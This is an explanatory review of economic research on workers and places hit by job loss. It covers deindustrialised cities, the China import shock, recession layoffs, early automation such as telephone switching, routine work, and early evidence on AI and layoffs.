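In the two decades before the peak, jobs grew at about the same rate in cities with many graduates as in cities with few. Afterwards the educated cities grew faster, and the gap widened with time. Among cities with the same manufacturing share, each extra percentage point in the graduate share was associated with job growth about 1 percentage point faster per decade. One point is a large difference in the graduate share, which averaged only about 4 percent at the peak. The comparison excludes Japan, which lacks early data on education.

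Graduates may have moved to cities they expected to prosper. To account for this, Gagliardi and colleagues related job growth only to the part of a city's graduate share predicted by its driving distance to the nearest college that existed 20 years before the peak. Cities closer to such colleges had more graduates. The estimate rose to between 1.3 and 3 points per decade, depending on the other controls. It changed little when they used only colleges that existed 50 years before the peak.

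If graduates had been choosing promising cities, this correction should have lowered the estimate. Instead the estimate rose, perhaps because old colleges help their cities in other ways, for example as large employers, or because college towns have attractions that people came to value more over time. The researchers acknowledge that the second explanation would undermine their method, but they found that cities near old colleges had not been growing faster before the peak.

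Matched examples show how hard it is to isolate the effect of education. In Ohio, manufacturing provided 39 percent of jobs in Toledo and 35 percent in Columbus in 1970. Over the next four decades, Columbus grew slightly faster than the national average while Toledo fell far behind. Columbus has a large university, but it is also the state capital, with government jobs that did not depend on factories. In England, Slough and Middlesbrough both had 44 percent of their jobs in manufacturing. Slough then outgrew Middlesbrough by 25 points a decade, but it is just outside London.

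Neighbouring towns often lost the same industry in the same years, so the 1,993 cities are not all separate cases. The steel towns of Ohio and Pennsylvania, for example, are closer to one case than to a dozen.

Hubs with more graduates did not keep more factory jobs. In Britain and the United States, the only countries with detailed enough data, their extra growth came from services that employ many graduates, such as finance, research and education. That estimate is imprecise. American hubs had unusually few graduates compared with the rest of the country. Gagliardi and colleagues calculate that if every city had had its country's average share, 30 percent of American hubs would have recovered instead of 17 percent. That calculation uses the larger, distance-based estimate, so the true effect could be smaller.

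### Service jobs after the China shock

More educated American areas also did better at replacing the factory jobs they lost after Chinese imports rose. *The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) used Census Bureau records of private workplaces from 1997 to 2007. It grouped commuting zones by their share of graduates in 1990, then split the less educated zones by their share of jobs in manufacturing. The table shows how much each group's average import shock changed employment per year, as a percentage of all local jobs.

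| Effect on | Educated areas | Less educated manufacturing areas |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.21% | −0.21% |
| Service jobs | +0.74% | +0.29% |
| All jobs | +0.53% | +0.08% |

Over ten years, the shock would have added about 5,300 jobs in an educated area with 100,000 jobs, and about 800 in a less educated manufacturing area. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the shock accounts for half of the difference in job growth between the two kinds of area.

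About 40 percent of the manufacturing jobs lost to the shock were counted as lost because an existing firm had switched a plant's main activity, typically from making machinery or electronics to designing, managing or distributing goods. Almost all of these plants were in educated areas. They usually cut some staff but did not close, so some factory workers may have kept a job there. The records don't show how many did, because they count jobs at each workplace without identifying the workers. Bloom and colleagues cite an analysis of linked worker records by Pierce and co-authors, which found that people who started in services gained pay while people who started in manufacturing had lasting losses.

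*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that in commuting zones with fewer college graduates, each extra percentage point of import competition had reduced the share of working-age people with a job by 2.5 points by 2019. Factory jobs accounted for 1.7 points of that drop, so these zones had lost other work too. Their working-age population did not shrink, and income per person stayed down.

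In zones with more graduates, the share of people with a job eventually rose, and income per person had nearly recovered by 2016. But each extra point of import competition reduced the working-age population of these zones by about 9 percent. The proportion of people working outside manufacturing rose more because people left than because new jobs were created. However, a 2025 study of employer records by Autor and colleagues found that the population of exposed zones had grown overall, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from people leaving.

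Bloom and colleagues attribute most of their disagreement with Autor's team to measurement, and they do not consider either team's choices simply right or wrong. They used newer industry codes, measured imports against the size of the American market instead of the number of workers, and started from 1997 instead of treating 2000 as the turning point. The size of the gain in service jobs is therefore uncertain, but both teams found that areas with more educated populations adjusted better.

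### Places with a wider mix of industries

Autor and colleagues also tested whether places with a wider mix of industries coped better. They measured specialisation by adding up the squares of each industry's share of local jobs:

specialisation(i) = Σ s(i,j)²

A zone with its jobs spread evenly over ten industries scores 0.10 for specialisation, while one with half its jobs in furniture and the rest spread evenly over five other industries scores 0.30. Job losses occurred mainly in the more specialised zones, and total employment hardly changed in the less specialised ones.

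The researchers call this result tentative, because most of the differences between the two groups could be due to chance. The less specialised group has only 103 zones, mostly large ones, so the benefit may come from their size. The result also applies only to shocks that hit whole industries, since when a single workplace closed in Germany, a strong local presence of their old industry helped displaced men.

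Places with large populations usually also have more educated workers and a wider mix of industries. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the 5 percent of commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age people in North Hickory had a factory job and 16 percent had a degree, compared with 17 percent and 34 percent in Raleigh-Cary, which had nearly four times the population. Autor and colleagues describe the damage to North Hickory as profound and long-lasting, but comparing the two places cannot show which of North Hickory's disadvantages mattered most.

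### How one loss leads to others

When a factory closes, its former workers spend less in local shops and put off repairs to their homes. Gagliardi and colleagues cite Moretti's 2010 estimate that an American city eventually loses 1.6 jobs in local services for each manufacturing job it loses. By that estimate, closing a plant with 1,000 workers would eventually eliminate a total of 2,600 jobs in the city. Estimates for Europe are smaller.

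Local government then has less to spend. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, found that house prices and business activity fell in American areas exposed to Chinese imports, relative to other areas. American local governments depend heavily on property and sales taxes, so their revenue fell and they provided fewer services. A town that loses revenue must cut spending, raise its tax rate or get help from elsewhere, and Feler and Senses found that state and federal governments could make up only part of the loss. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022) repeated the analysis with samples built in different ways, and the results generally held.

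Falling house prices also affect who stays. A city's houses remain when its jobs disappear, so rents and prices fall. *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks* (Notowidigdo, 2020) covers 215 American metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2000. Population grew strongly when demand for workers rose but hardly shrank when demand fell by the same amount, and the difference was larger for workers without a degree. Notowidigdo concludes that these workers stay mainly because lower rents and public benefits make up for part of their lost wages, and that moving does not cost them much more than it costs graduates. For example, a worker whose pay falls by $200 a month and whose rent falls by $150 is only $50 worse off, and so has little to gain by leaving.

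Everyone in this model rents, so it does not test whether homeowners are unable to move. A family that owes $120,000 on a house now worth $100,000 would have to find $20,000 to sell it. Autor and colleagues suggest that such losses may keep some owners from leaving and may also slow business creation, because many founders borrow against their homes.

The people who leave are often the ones the local economy most needs. In the 2021 study, exposed zones lost population only among immigrants and US-born people aged 25 to 39. Notowidigdo notes that the share of adults with a degree also tends to fall after a city loses jobs. A declining town can therefore lose the graduates whose presence predicts recovery and become less attractive to new employers.

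Lower wages and cheap property could also attract employers and stop the decline, but it can last for decades. Autor and colleagues found that employment rates in American regions that depended on coal were still low more than 25 years after the industry's downturn began in 1980.

### Pittsburgh and its steelworkers

Gagliardi and colleagues use Pittsburgh as their main example of recovery. The city lost a third of its population when its steel, railway and mining industries collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s. It kept two strong research universities, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh, and later drew employers in life sciences, robotics and other technology. Research spending per person in the region is now two and a half times the American average. Gagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that Pittsburgh is not a typical hub and that state policies may have contributed.

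The steelworkers who lost their jobs during the collapse did much worse. In the Pennsylvania records that Jacobson and colleagues used, workers from steel and other primary metals still earned far less than expected five years after leaving their jobs. The weak economy around Pittsburgh explained only part of displaced workers' losses.

Those records cover the whole state and stop in 1986, so they do not show whether any steelworkers later benefited from the city's recovery. For many, the recovery probably came too late. Someone displaced at 45 in 1982 turned 65 in 2002, and much of the new work required a degree. Others had disappeared from the state's pay records. They may have found good jobs in other states or never worked again, but neither outcome would change the number of jobs in Pittsburgh.

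## When many workers lose their jobs at once

Many of Pittsburgh's steelworkers lost their jobs in the early 1980s, when American unemployment rose above 8 percent and few other employers were hiring. Most studies of displacement describe easier conditions, in which one employer closes or shrinks while others are still hiring. When jobs are scarce, displaced workers lose far more, and help that gets one of them a job may keep another job seeker from getting it.

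### Losing a job in a recession

Davis and von Wachter used American Social Security records to compare men displaced in good and bad years between 1980 and 2005. The men were 50 or younger, had worked for their employer for at least three years and lost their jobs in mass layoffs at firms with 50 or more staff. The researchers added up each group's losses over twenty years:

total loss = Σ(s = 1 to 10) d(s)/1.05^(s−1) + Σ(s = 11 to 20) d(10)·(1−λ)^(s−10)/1.05^(s−1)

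Here d(s) is the average earnings loss in year s, and 1.05 reflects the discount rate of 5 percent a year. Many of the men had lost their jobs too recently to have twenty years of records, so from year 11 the formula takes the loss in year 10 and shrinks it at a steady rate, λ, estimated from layoffs with longer records.

The table gives the totals in years of former earnings and applies them to a man who earned $50,000 a year.

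| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss in years of former earnings | Loss for a man on $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1.06 | $53,000 |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | $78,000 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | $79,000 |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | $103,500 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $141,000 |

With the same discounting, the loss in the top row is equivalent to about $4,050 a year for twenty years, and the loss in the bottom row to about $10,800 a year.

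In the first year, men displaced in recessions earned 39 percent less than expected, and men displaced in expansions 25 percent less. Both gaps then narrowed at about the same pace, so the state of the economy at the time of the layoff seems to have affected the initial loss more than the speed of recovery. Ten to twenty years later, men displaced in recessions still earned 15 to 20 percent less than expected, and men displaced in expansions about 10 percent less.

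The bottom row covers only about two years, both in the early 1980s, when steel and other heavy industries were collapsing, so it may partly reflect which jobs disappeared. But losses also rose with unemployment in the rest of the table. Across all the years, an increase in unemployment from 5 to 9 percent went with an increase in the loss from 1.6 to 2.5 years of earnings. Unemployment explained only about a quarter of the variation between years, so it predicts the average loss roughly.

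Recessions also removed much of the advantage that young workers usually have. Men aged 21 to 30 lost 8 percent of their expected later earnings if they were displaced in an expansion and 22 percent if displaced in a recession. For men aged 51 to 60, the loss rose from 23 percent in expansions to 31 percent in recessions. The older men's figures cover only ten years, so the levels are not quite comparable, but the young men's loss nearly tripled while the older men's rose by about a third. Women aged 21 to 50 lost 1.3 years of earnings if displaced in an expansion and 3.3 years if displaced in a recession.

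### Why losses grow in a downturn

In Germany, workers laid off in recessions lost more earnings than those laid off in booms, mostly because of what happened to them after the layoff rather than because employers laid off different people. Schmieder and colleagues found that the loss of earnings in the first years after a layoff rose from 13 percent at the peak of the business cycle to 25 percent at the trough. Adjusting for the workers' usual pay, experience and length of service, and for their old employer's wage premium, barely changed this relationship.

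Time out of work roughly doubled in downturns, from a little over two months in good years. The average wage loss was about 7 percent, but it was about 13 percent for men displaced in a year when unemployment rose by two percentage points. Differences in employers' pay premiums accounted for roughly half of this extra loss, as more workers displaced in a downturn ended up at employers that pay similar workers less.

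The longer time out of work also helped explain the extra wage loss, but about half of its effect came from the lower premiums at the firms that eventually hired these workers. Workers changed industry or occupation more often in recessions, but this explained little of the extra loss once the researchers allowed for premiums. Unemployment benefits narrowed the difference between good and bad years by only about 15 percent.

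These calculations divide the loss into parts but do not establish what caused it. A man who ends up at a low-paying firm after a recession might have had weaker prospects in any year.

The usual models of unemployment have trouble explaining losses of this size. In them, people who lose a job search for a while and then find another. Davis and von Wachter also tried a model in which people restart in badly paid jobs and work their way up, but it produced losses less than a quarter as large as the real ones, and they hardly varied with the state of the economy. Longer searches alone therefore seem unable to explain why laid-off workers lose so much more in a bad year.

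Some people did not get back to work for years. *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (Yagan, 2019) compared American areas where unemployment rose by different amounts between 2007 and 2009. Each extra percentage point of increase reduced the share of working-age people with a job in 2015 by more than 0.3 points. People from an area where unemployment rose by 7 points were therefore at least 1.2 points less likely to have a job that year than people from an area where it rose by 3. Applied to the whole country, the estimate accounts for over half of the fall in the employment rate between 2007 and 2015, after adjusting for population ageing. As with the estimates for Chinese imports, this national figure depends on assumptions that a comparison between areas cannot test.

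The effect was larger for older people and low earners. It also appeared among people who had been through a mass layoff, so more layoffs in the harder-hit areas don't fully explain it. Disability insurance and moving away offset little of the lost income.

### When a large local employer cuts jobs

A single layoff can also make local jobs scarce if it is large enough. In *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2017) studied German plants that cut at least 500 jobs at once between 1981 and 2004. The plants made goods or services sold beyond the region, employed about 8,100 people on average and paid 27 percent more than the typical local plant. The average layoff eliminated 1.9 percent of the district's jobs.

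The researchers paired each district with another with a similar mix of industries, ages and skills. Employment had grown at the same rate in both during the four years before the layoff, although the researchers had not matched districts on growth. Most of the layoffs took place in recessions, but the paired district went through the same recession, so the comparison isolates the effect of the layoff.

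The district with the layoff had lost 3.7 percent of its jobs relative to its pair after four years and 6.5 percent after ten. A district with 100,000 jobs would lose about 1,900 in the layoff and have 6,500 fewer jobs than its pair a decade later. Other employers accounted for more than half of the ten-year loss.

These other employers did not begin to lose jobs until a year after the layoff. A shock to the whole region would have affected them at the same time as the plant, so the delay suggests that the layoff caused their losses. Firms in the same broad industry as the plant lost the most, about 5 percent of their jobs after four years, compared with 2.4 percent in other industries that sell outside the region. Shops and other local services lost about 0.4 jobs for each job cut in the layoff, far below Moretti's estimate of 1.6 for the United States. Neighbouring districts were unaffected,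 and local wages hardly fell.

Earlier studies of plant closures did not find such spillovers, and Gathmann and colleagues attribute this to the much smaller number of jobs involved. *How do mass lay-offs affect regional economies?*, a later working paper on small European regions, found that mass layoffs between 2008 and 2018 also had lasting negative effects on employment.

Employment fell much less among people who had worked in the German districts before the layoff than in the districts themselves. Four years later, these people were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to have a job than people in the paired districts. Those under 50 were as likely to have a job as their counterparts, because many found work in other districts. Those over 50 rarely moved and were 3.4 points less likely to have a job. Most of the drop in local employment came from fewer people taking jobs in the district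 than otherwise would have.

These figures cover everyone who worked in the district, most of whom had not lost their jobs in the layoff. The workers the plant laid off were still almost 40 percentage points less likely to have a job after four years. Many were over 50 and could take early retirement with generous severance pay, so some probably left work by choice. Laid-off workers who found work had wages about 8 percent lower.

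The German results seem to conflict with the American evidence that recessions hurt young displaced workers badly. But the American figures measure displaced workers' earnings, while the German ones measure whether people who had worked in the district, displaced or not, had any job. The shocks also differed. Young Germans could leave a district that had lost a major employer for one that had not, but there are fewer such places in a national recession. Local conditions matter more where people cannot or will not move, and Athey and colleagues found that weak Swedish labour markets did the most harm to workers who were already vulnerable.

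### Jobs gained at someone else's expense

When many people compete for few vacancies, a programme may help one job seeker by moving them ahead of another. Economists call this crowding out. An ordinary trial compares people who got help with people who did not, so it cannot detect whether the programme made the second group worse off.

Suppose that two similar cities each have 100 job seekers and 20 permanent jobs to fill. In the first, nobody gets help and 20 people find permanent jobs. In the second, an employment office helps 50 people chosen at random. Twelve of them find permanent jobs, as do 8 of the 50 who got no help. A trial in the second city alone would show success rates of 24 and 16 percent, a gain of 8 percentage points. But both cities filled 20 jobs. Compared with the 20 percent success rate in the first city, the help raised the rate by 4 points for people who got it and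 lowered it by 4 points for everyone else.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this kind of comparison in a trial of job placement help for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible people who would get help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), then randomly chose who those people would be.

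After eight months, people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have stable jobs than those who were not. Crépon and colleagues found that these gains did not last and came partly at the expense of eligible people who got no help. This crowding out was worse in weak labour markets and where participants competed mainly with other educated workers. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

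The trial covered young jobseekers and did not include long training courses, so other programmes for displaced workers might crowd out other jobseekers more or less than it did. But it gives reason to doubt that gains measured on a small scale would hold if many people got the same help. In the American study of wage insurance, for example, workers over and under 50 probably applied for many of the same jobs, so part of the measured gain may have come from older workers taking jobs the younger group would otherwise have got. Training should cause less crowding out when it prepares people for jobs that employers are struggling to fill.

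Contacts may also predict who recovers while adding few jobs overall. Hellerstein and colleagues found that neighbourhood networks matched workers to vacancies as well in the 2008 recession as before it. But if twenty people apply for one vacancy, a neighbour's recommendation may mostly determine which of them gets it.

### Starting work in a bad year

Employers can also shrink by hiring fewer people, and those who miss out do not count as displaced. After the large German layoffs, the number of people aged 16 to 25 who moved into local jobs over four years fell by an amount equal to 5.4 percent of that age group's earlier employment. The equivalent drop was 1.9 percent for those aged 26 to 50, and there was hardly any change for older people.

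People who find their first job in a recession tend to start on lower pay. A 2012 study by Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz covered Canadian men who left college between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. A typical recession, in which unemployment rose by about 5 percentage points, reduced graduates' earnings by about 9 percent at first. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten.

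The graduates began at lower-paying employers and caught up mainly by moving to better ones. Those whose college and subject usually led to high pay moved quickly and lost little, while those with the weakest prospects could fall behind permanently. Schmieder and colleagues see a similarity to their own results, in which displaced workers also go to lower-paying employers in a downturn.

Lisa Kahn found longer-lasting wage losses in a 2010 study of white American men who finished college between 1979 and 1989. Each extra percentage point of unemployment at graduation was associated with wages 6 to 7 percent lower at first and still about 2.5 percent lower 15 years later. The Canadian estimates use far more records, so they are probably a better guide to the size of the loss.

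Both studies cover only college graduates. Hannes Schwandt and Till von Wachter (2019) looked at Americans of all education levels and found that entering work in a recession lowered earnings for about ten years. The losses were larger for non-white workers and for those who had not finished high school, and government support offset only part of them.

For most graduates, starting work in a recession therefore cost less than losing an established job in one. New workers have no long service or firm wage premium to lose, and they change employers often in their first years, so they have more chances to move up when hiring recovers. A 50-year-old who loses a job in the same recession has fewer years to wait for those chances and is less likely to move for them.

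## Workers displaced by earlier automation

Many employers hire again after a recession for the kinds of jobs they cut, but they usually don't after a machine takes over a task, so workers displaced by technology might find it harder to recover than others. The evidence partly supports this. Displaced workers lost more if the work in their occupation had changed or was mostly routine, but people in occupations that declined slowly lost little on average. Few researchers could identify layoffs caused by technology, and the clearest case dates from the 1920s and 1930s.

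### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the main telephone company and the country's largest employer, installed mechanical switches in more than half of the network, so callers could dial for themselves.

Cities got dial telephones at different times. Worcester, Massachusetts, got them in June 1930 and Lowell, in the same state, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to study 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, where the telephone company usually switched all customers to dial at once. After the switch, the number of young women working as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 percent.

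To find out what happened to women already working as operators, the researchers linked census records ten years apart. Women often changed their surname when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to find them again. They matched each operator with working women from the same neighbourhood who were similar in age, race, marital status and number of children. They then measured how far operators had fallen behind these neighbours in cities that converted, and subtracted the same gap in cities that did not.

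| Effect of conversion ten years later, in percentage points | Aged 16–20 at the start | Aged 21–25 | Aged 26 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Working at all | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation than before, if working | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

Older operators were the most likely to have made a career of the job, and about half of the older operators who lost it stopped working. The effect on younger women's employment is less certain. Conversion made operators of all ages only about 1 percentage point more likely to have another job in the telephone industry, and hardly any more likely to run a private switchboard for another employer. Women who kept working ended up in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than those they would otherwise have reached.

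The 5 percent is based on women's median pay in each occupation in 1940, the first year the census recorded pay, so it cannot show what any one operator lost. The ten-year gap also leaves out the period just after the conversion. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities covered by a 1933 government report, 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less.

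### The women who came after

Young women who reached working age after a conversion were about as likely to have a job as those before them. The margin of error does not rule out a small fall, even one as large as the loss of operator jobs, but Feigenbaum and Gross also found growth in other occupations that roughly matched that loss.

| Change in the share of young working women, in percentage points | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
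|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Those in their early twenties mostly found office work that paid about as well as switchboard work. Teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less.

These newcomers had not spent years learning a job that no longer existed, and employers were looking for women like them. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries in that city before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. The researchers think employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. They found no sign that the young women pushed other groups out of these jobs or that wages fell, although their wage data cannot rule out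 a change of 10 percent either way.

New jobs did not appear everywhere. After a conversion, young women's employment fell in cities where the Great Depression began most severely, and tended to fall in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing. The operators also held only about 2 percent of young women's jobs.

### Occupations that changed before the layoff

Few occupations disappear as completely as the local telephone operator. More often the occupation survives but employers start asking for different skills. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured this with online job advertisements:

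exposure(o) = share of adverts in occupation o asking for computer or software skills in 2017 − the same share in 2007

Braxton and Taska combined a measure of each occupation's exposure to technological change with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of displaced workers. Relative to their old pay, workers from an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average earned about 3.4 percent less in their next job than workers from an occupation with average exposure. Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

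They explain this with a simple model. Suppose 100 draughtsmen earn $50,000 each, and new software raises the pay for new jobs in the occupation to $55,000, but only for people who can use it. Those who can't use it keep their old jobs until the firm lays them off, and then have to take other work at $40,000. If 40 lack the skill, a layoff costs each of them $10,000 while the other 60 gain $5,000 each, so the average loss is $1,000. If fewer than a third lacked the skill, workers would gain on average.

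Braxton and Taska report several results in the *Online Appendix* (2022) that fit the model. Among displaced workers who changed occupation, nearly 80 percent of those from the most exposed occupations moved to one that required fewer computer skills, compared with 30 percent of those from the least exposed. Exposure cost people who found work within seven weeks as much as it cost those who took longer, so their skills had probably fallen behind while they still had the old job. Rising demand for social or manual skills made no clear difference.

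The exposed occupations were not shrinking, and average pay in them grew slightly faster than in other occupations. Counting jobs would therefore not have shown which workers were at risk.

The effect was nearly the same for younger and older workers, for men and women, and for people with more and less education. The estimate covers only people who found another job, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the experience of the older telephone operators, many of whom had stopped working.

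The survey also has no comparison group, and the 45 percent overlaps with the shares that other economists attribute to lost firm wage premiums. In a short summary, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, Braxton and Taska suggest that policies to encourage retraining during unemployment may help. Their results show that workers lacked skills but don't show that a course would have supplied them.

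German evidence points the same way over a longer period. Ivanov (2024), in *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be*, used a large household survey that asked workers for their main task. He measured how far an occupation had moved between two years as

distance = 1 − Σ q(j)·q′(j) / √(Σ q(j)² · Σ q′(j)²)

where q(j) and q′(j) are the shares of workers whose main task was j in the earlier and the later year. If 80 percent of an occupation's workers mainly made things and 20 percent set up machines, and the split later became 50–50, the distance is 0.14. An occupation that did not change scores 0, and one whose tasks were all replaced scores 1.

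Ivanov then compared workers whose plants had closed by how much their occupations had changed since they entered them. The quarter with the most change lost up to 90 percent more in earnings than the quarter with hardly any. He accounted for what happened to workers in similarly changed occupations who kept their jobs, so the extra loss came from the combination of a changed occupation and a closure. Most of the extra loss came from longer unemployment and switching occupations. People who returned to the same occupation faced no consistent penalty, though they may have been the ones who had kept up with the changes. The draft is preliminary, and tasks can change for reasons other than technology, such as a reorganisation.

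### Routine work and layoffs blamed on technology

Other researchers have compared displaced workers by how routine their old jobs were, because machines and software have mostly taken over repetitive tasks that follow clear rules. Uwe Blien, Wolfgang Dauth and Duncan Roth (2021) studied mass layoffs in Germany and found that workers from more routine occupations had larger and longer-lasting earnings losses. At first, they lost more mainly because they worked fewer days. Ivanov cites two more studies with the same general result. Routine work was also one of the best predictors of large losses after the Swedish closures.

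These workers did not necessarily lose their jobs to technology. A factory may close because it lost a customer, and its machine operators may then find that other factories have automated the same work. Workers in routine jobs also tend to have less schooling, which by itself predicts larger losses.

The few studies that try to isolate layoffs caused by technology reach different conclusions. *Trade Sensitivity, Technology, and Labor Displacement*, an older American study, found that people in industries that invested heavily in computers were more likely to lose their jobs, but did no worse afterwards than other displaced workers and were more likely to keep their health insurance. Its results often changed with the period and the method. *Training, technological changes, and displacement*, which covers the 1990s, found larger earnings losses among older Americans displaced by technological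 change. These workers had been earning more for each year of service, partly because they and their firms had shared the returns to training that was useful only at those firms. New technology made that training worthless, so they had more pay to lose.

Both studies infer the cause of a job loss from the worker's industry or occupation. Industries that buy many computers also lay people off for other reasons, which would make any difference between job losses caused by automation and other job losses harder to detect.

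### Workers at firms and in occupations that automated

Some researchers follow everyone exposed to a technology, whether or not they lost a job. Per-Anders Edin and co-authors (2023) followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and compared those whose occupations later declined with similar workers whose occupations did not. The decline cost the average worker only about 2 to 5 percent of total earnings over those years. Workers who had been among the lowest paid in their occupation lost about 8 to 11 percent.

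*Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2019) studied Dutch firms in the years after they spent unusually large sums on automation. Their workers became more likely to leave and spent more time out of work. Over five years, the average worker lost roughly a tenth of one year's earnings, far less than workers typically lose in a mass layoff. Older and longer-serving workers lost more.

Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors (2021) found that German areas with more industrial robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained about as many in services. Existing manufacturing workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often doing different tasks at the same plant. The loss fell mostly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing. In the telephone industry, the loss fell mostly on existing workers. A converted telephone exchange needed almost no local operators, whereas German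 manufacturers still had other work for their employees.

How workers fared also depended on whether a technology replaced them or helped them. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks and linked the results to American earnings records. Technologies that took over workers' tasks lowered earnings growth and made job loss more likely for all kinds of workers. Technologies that made workers more productive raised employment and total pay in the occupation, but older and highly paid workers already in it still tended to lose. Their experience was probably less valuable once the work had changed, while newcomers learned the new methods from the start.

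### Why slow decline cost less

The small average losses in Sweden and the Netherlands are consistent with large losses among the people laid off there. If one in ten workers in a declining occupation loses their job and earns 30 percent less afterward, and the other nine lose nothing, the average loss is 3 percent. That is within the Swedish range, but the displaced workers have lost as much as many of those in the studies of mass layoffs.

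Slow decline also causes fewer layoffs. An occupation that shrinks by 20 percent in ten years loses about 2.2 percent of its jobs a year. If careers last forty years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so employers could in principle make the whole cut by not replacing them. They could not do that when they needed to remove half of a city's operators at once. When employers stop hiring, it hurts young people looking for a first job, as it did in Germany, but they can more easily choose another occupation.

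Even displaced workers might do better in a slow decline than in a sudden one. Those who see it coming may have time to look for another job while they are still being paid, as some high earners in American industries exposed to Chinese imports seem to have done. Displaced workers also compete with fewer former colleagues for the same vacancies. Both explanations are plausible, but the studies don't test them separately.

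### How fast occupations changed in the past

Most past change was slow. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, measured the pace of change in the United States since 1880 with an index they call churn:

churn = Σ |share(o, end of decade) − share(o, start of decade)|

Here share(o) is occupation group o's share of all jobs, and the sum covers 20 broad groups. For example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points to the sum. Business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which adds 1.4 points.

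By this measure, 1940 to 1970 was the most disruptive period, as people left farms and railways for offices and other work. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the least disruptive on record. Farm work fell from more than 40 percent of jobs in 1880 to about 3 percent in 1970, but the decline took ninety years, so many farmers' children could take up other work without anyone losing a job.

Much of the research on displaced workers covers layoffs in calmer decades, when most people who lost a job in one occupation could look for work in another that was fairly stable. Occupational churn was higher between 2010 and 2022 than in any decade since the 1970s, although the pandemic may account for part of that. The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, and their share of jobs fell by about a quarter. Over the same decade, the number of people stocking shelves and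 filling orders grew by about a million, many of them in online retailers' warehouses.

Churn counts only movement between broad groups of occupations, not layoffs or changes in the work within an occupation. The rise in computer requirements that Braxton and Taska linked to larger losses happened mostly in years when churn was low.

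## Early evidence on job loss from AI

So far, AI may have reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs. American studies have found no clear rise in layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI, but young people are finding fewer openings in exposed industries. People who were never hired do not count as displaced, so research on displaced workers' earnings losses excludes them. Economists have tried to predict which current workers would cope worst if AI replaced them.

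### Layoffs

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 3.3 million Americans were displaced from long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025, 746,000 more than between 2021 and 2023. They were about as likely as the earlier group to have found another job, but about 49 percent of those back in full-time work earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. Slower growth in pay and prices probably explains some of that fall, since the Bureau doesn't adjust earnings for inflation.

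The survey cannot link any of this to AI. A bookkeeper replaced by AI would probably be counted among workers whose positions were abolished, along with people who lost their jobs in a merger. Manufacturing accounted for 215,000 of the 746,000, so some of the increase probably had little to do with AI.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons employers give for announced job cuts. Employers cited AI for 54,836 planned cuts in 2025, according to figures published by WorldatWork, an association for pay and benefits specialists. The total since 2023 was 79,449, or 3 percent of all announced cuts. Even if all of those cuts took place, they would equal only about 1 percent of the 7.4 million workers displaced between 2023 and 2025.

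The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high. Brookings' review of the evidence, *Research on AI and the labor market*, points out that a chief executive may prefer blaming AI to admitting to having hired too many people during the pandemic. The count could also be too low, because a firm that lets a few clerks go each quarter makes no announcement.

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) compares changes in more and less exposed occupations as generative AI spread, rather than relying on employers' explanations. If AI were causing layoffs, moves from work into unemployment should have risen more in the more exposed occupations. They did rise slightly more, and job postings fell slightly more, but both differences could be due to chance. The margins of error rule out mass displacement but not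 a modest increase in job loss. The paper also cites similar results from Californian unemployment claims and a 2025 Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found limited effects on employment and wages.

All of this evidence covers AI that firms had adopted by about the start of 2026. When Brookings published its review, fewer than one in five American firms used AI. The review cautions that even sound findings could soon be out of date because the technology is improving quickly.

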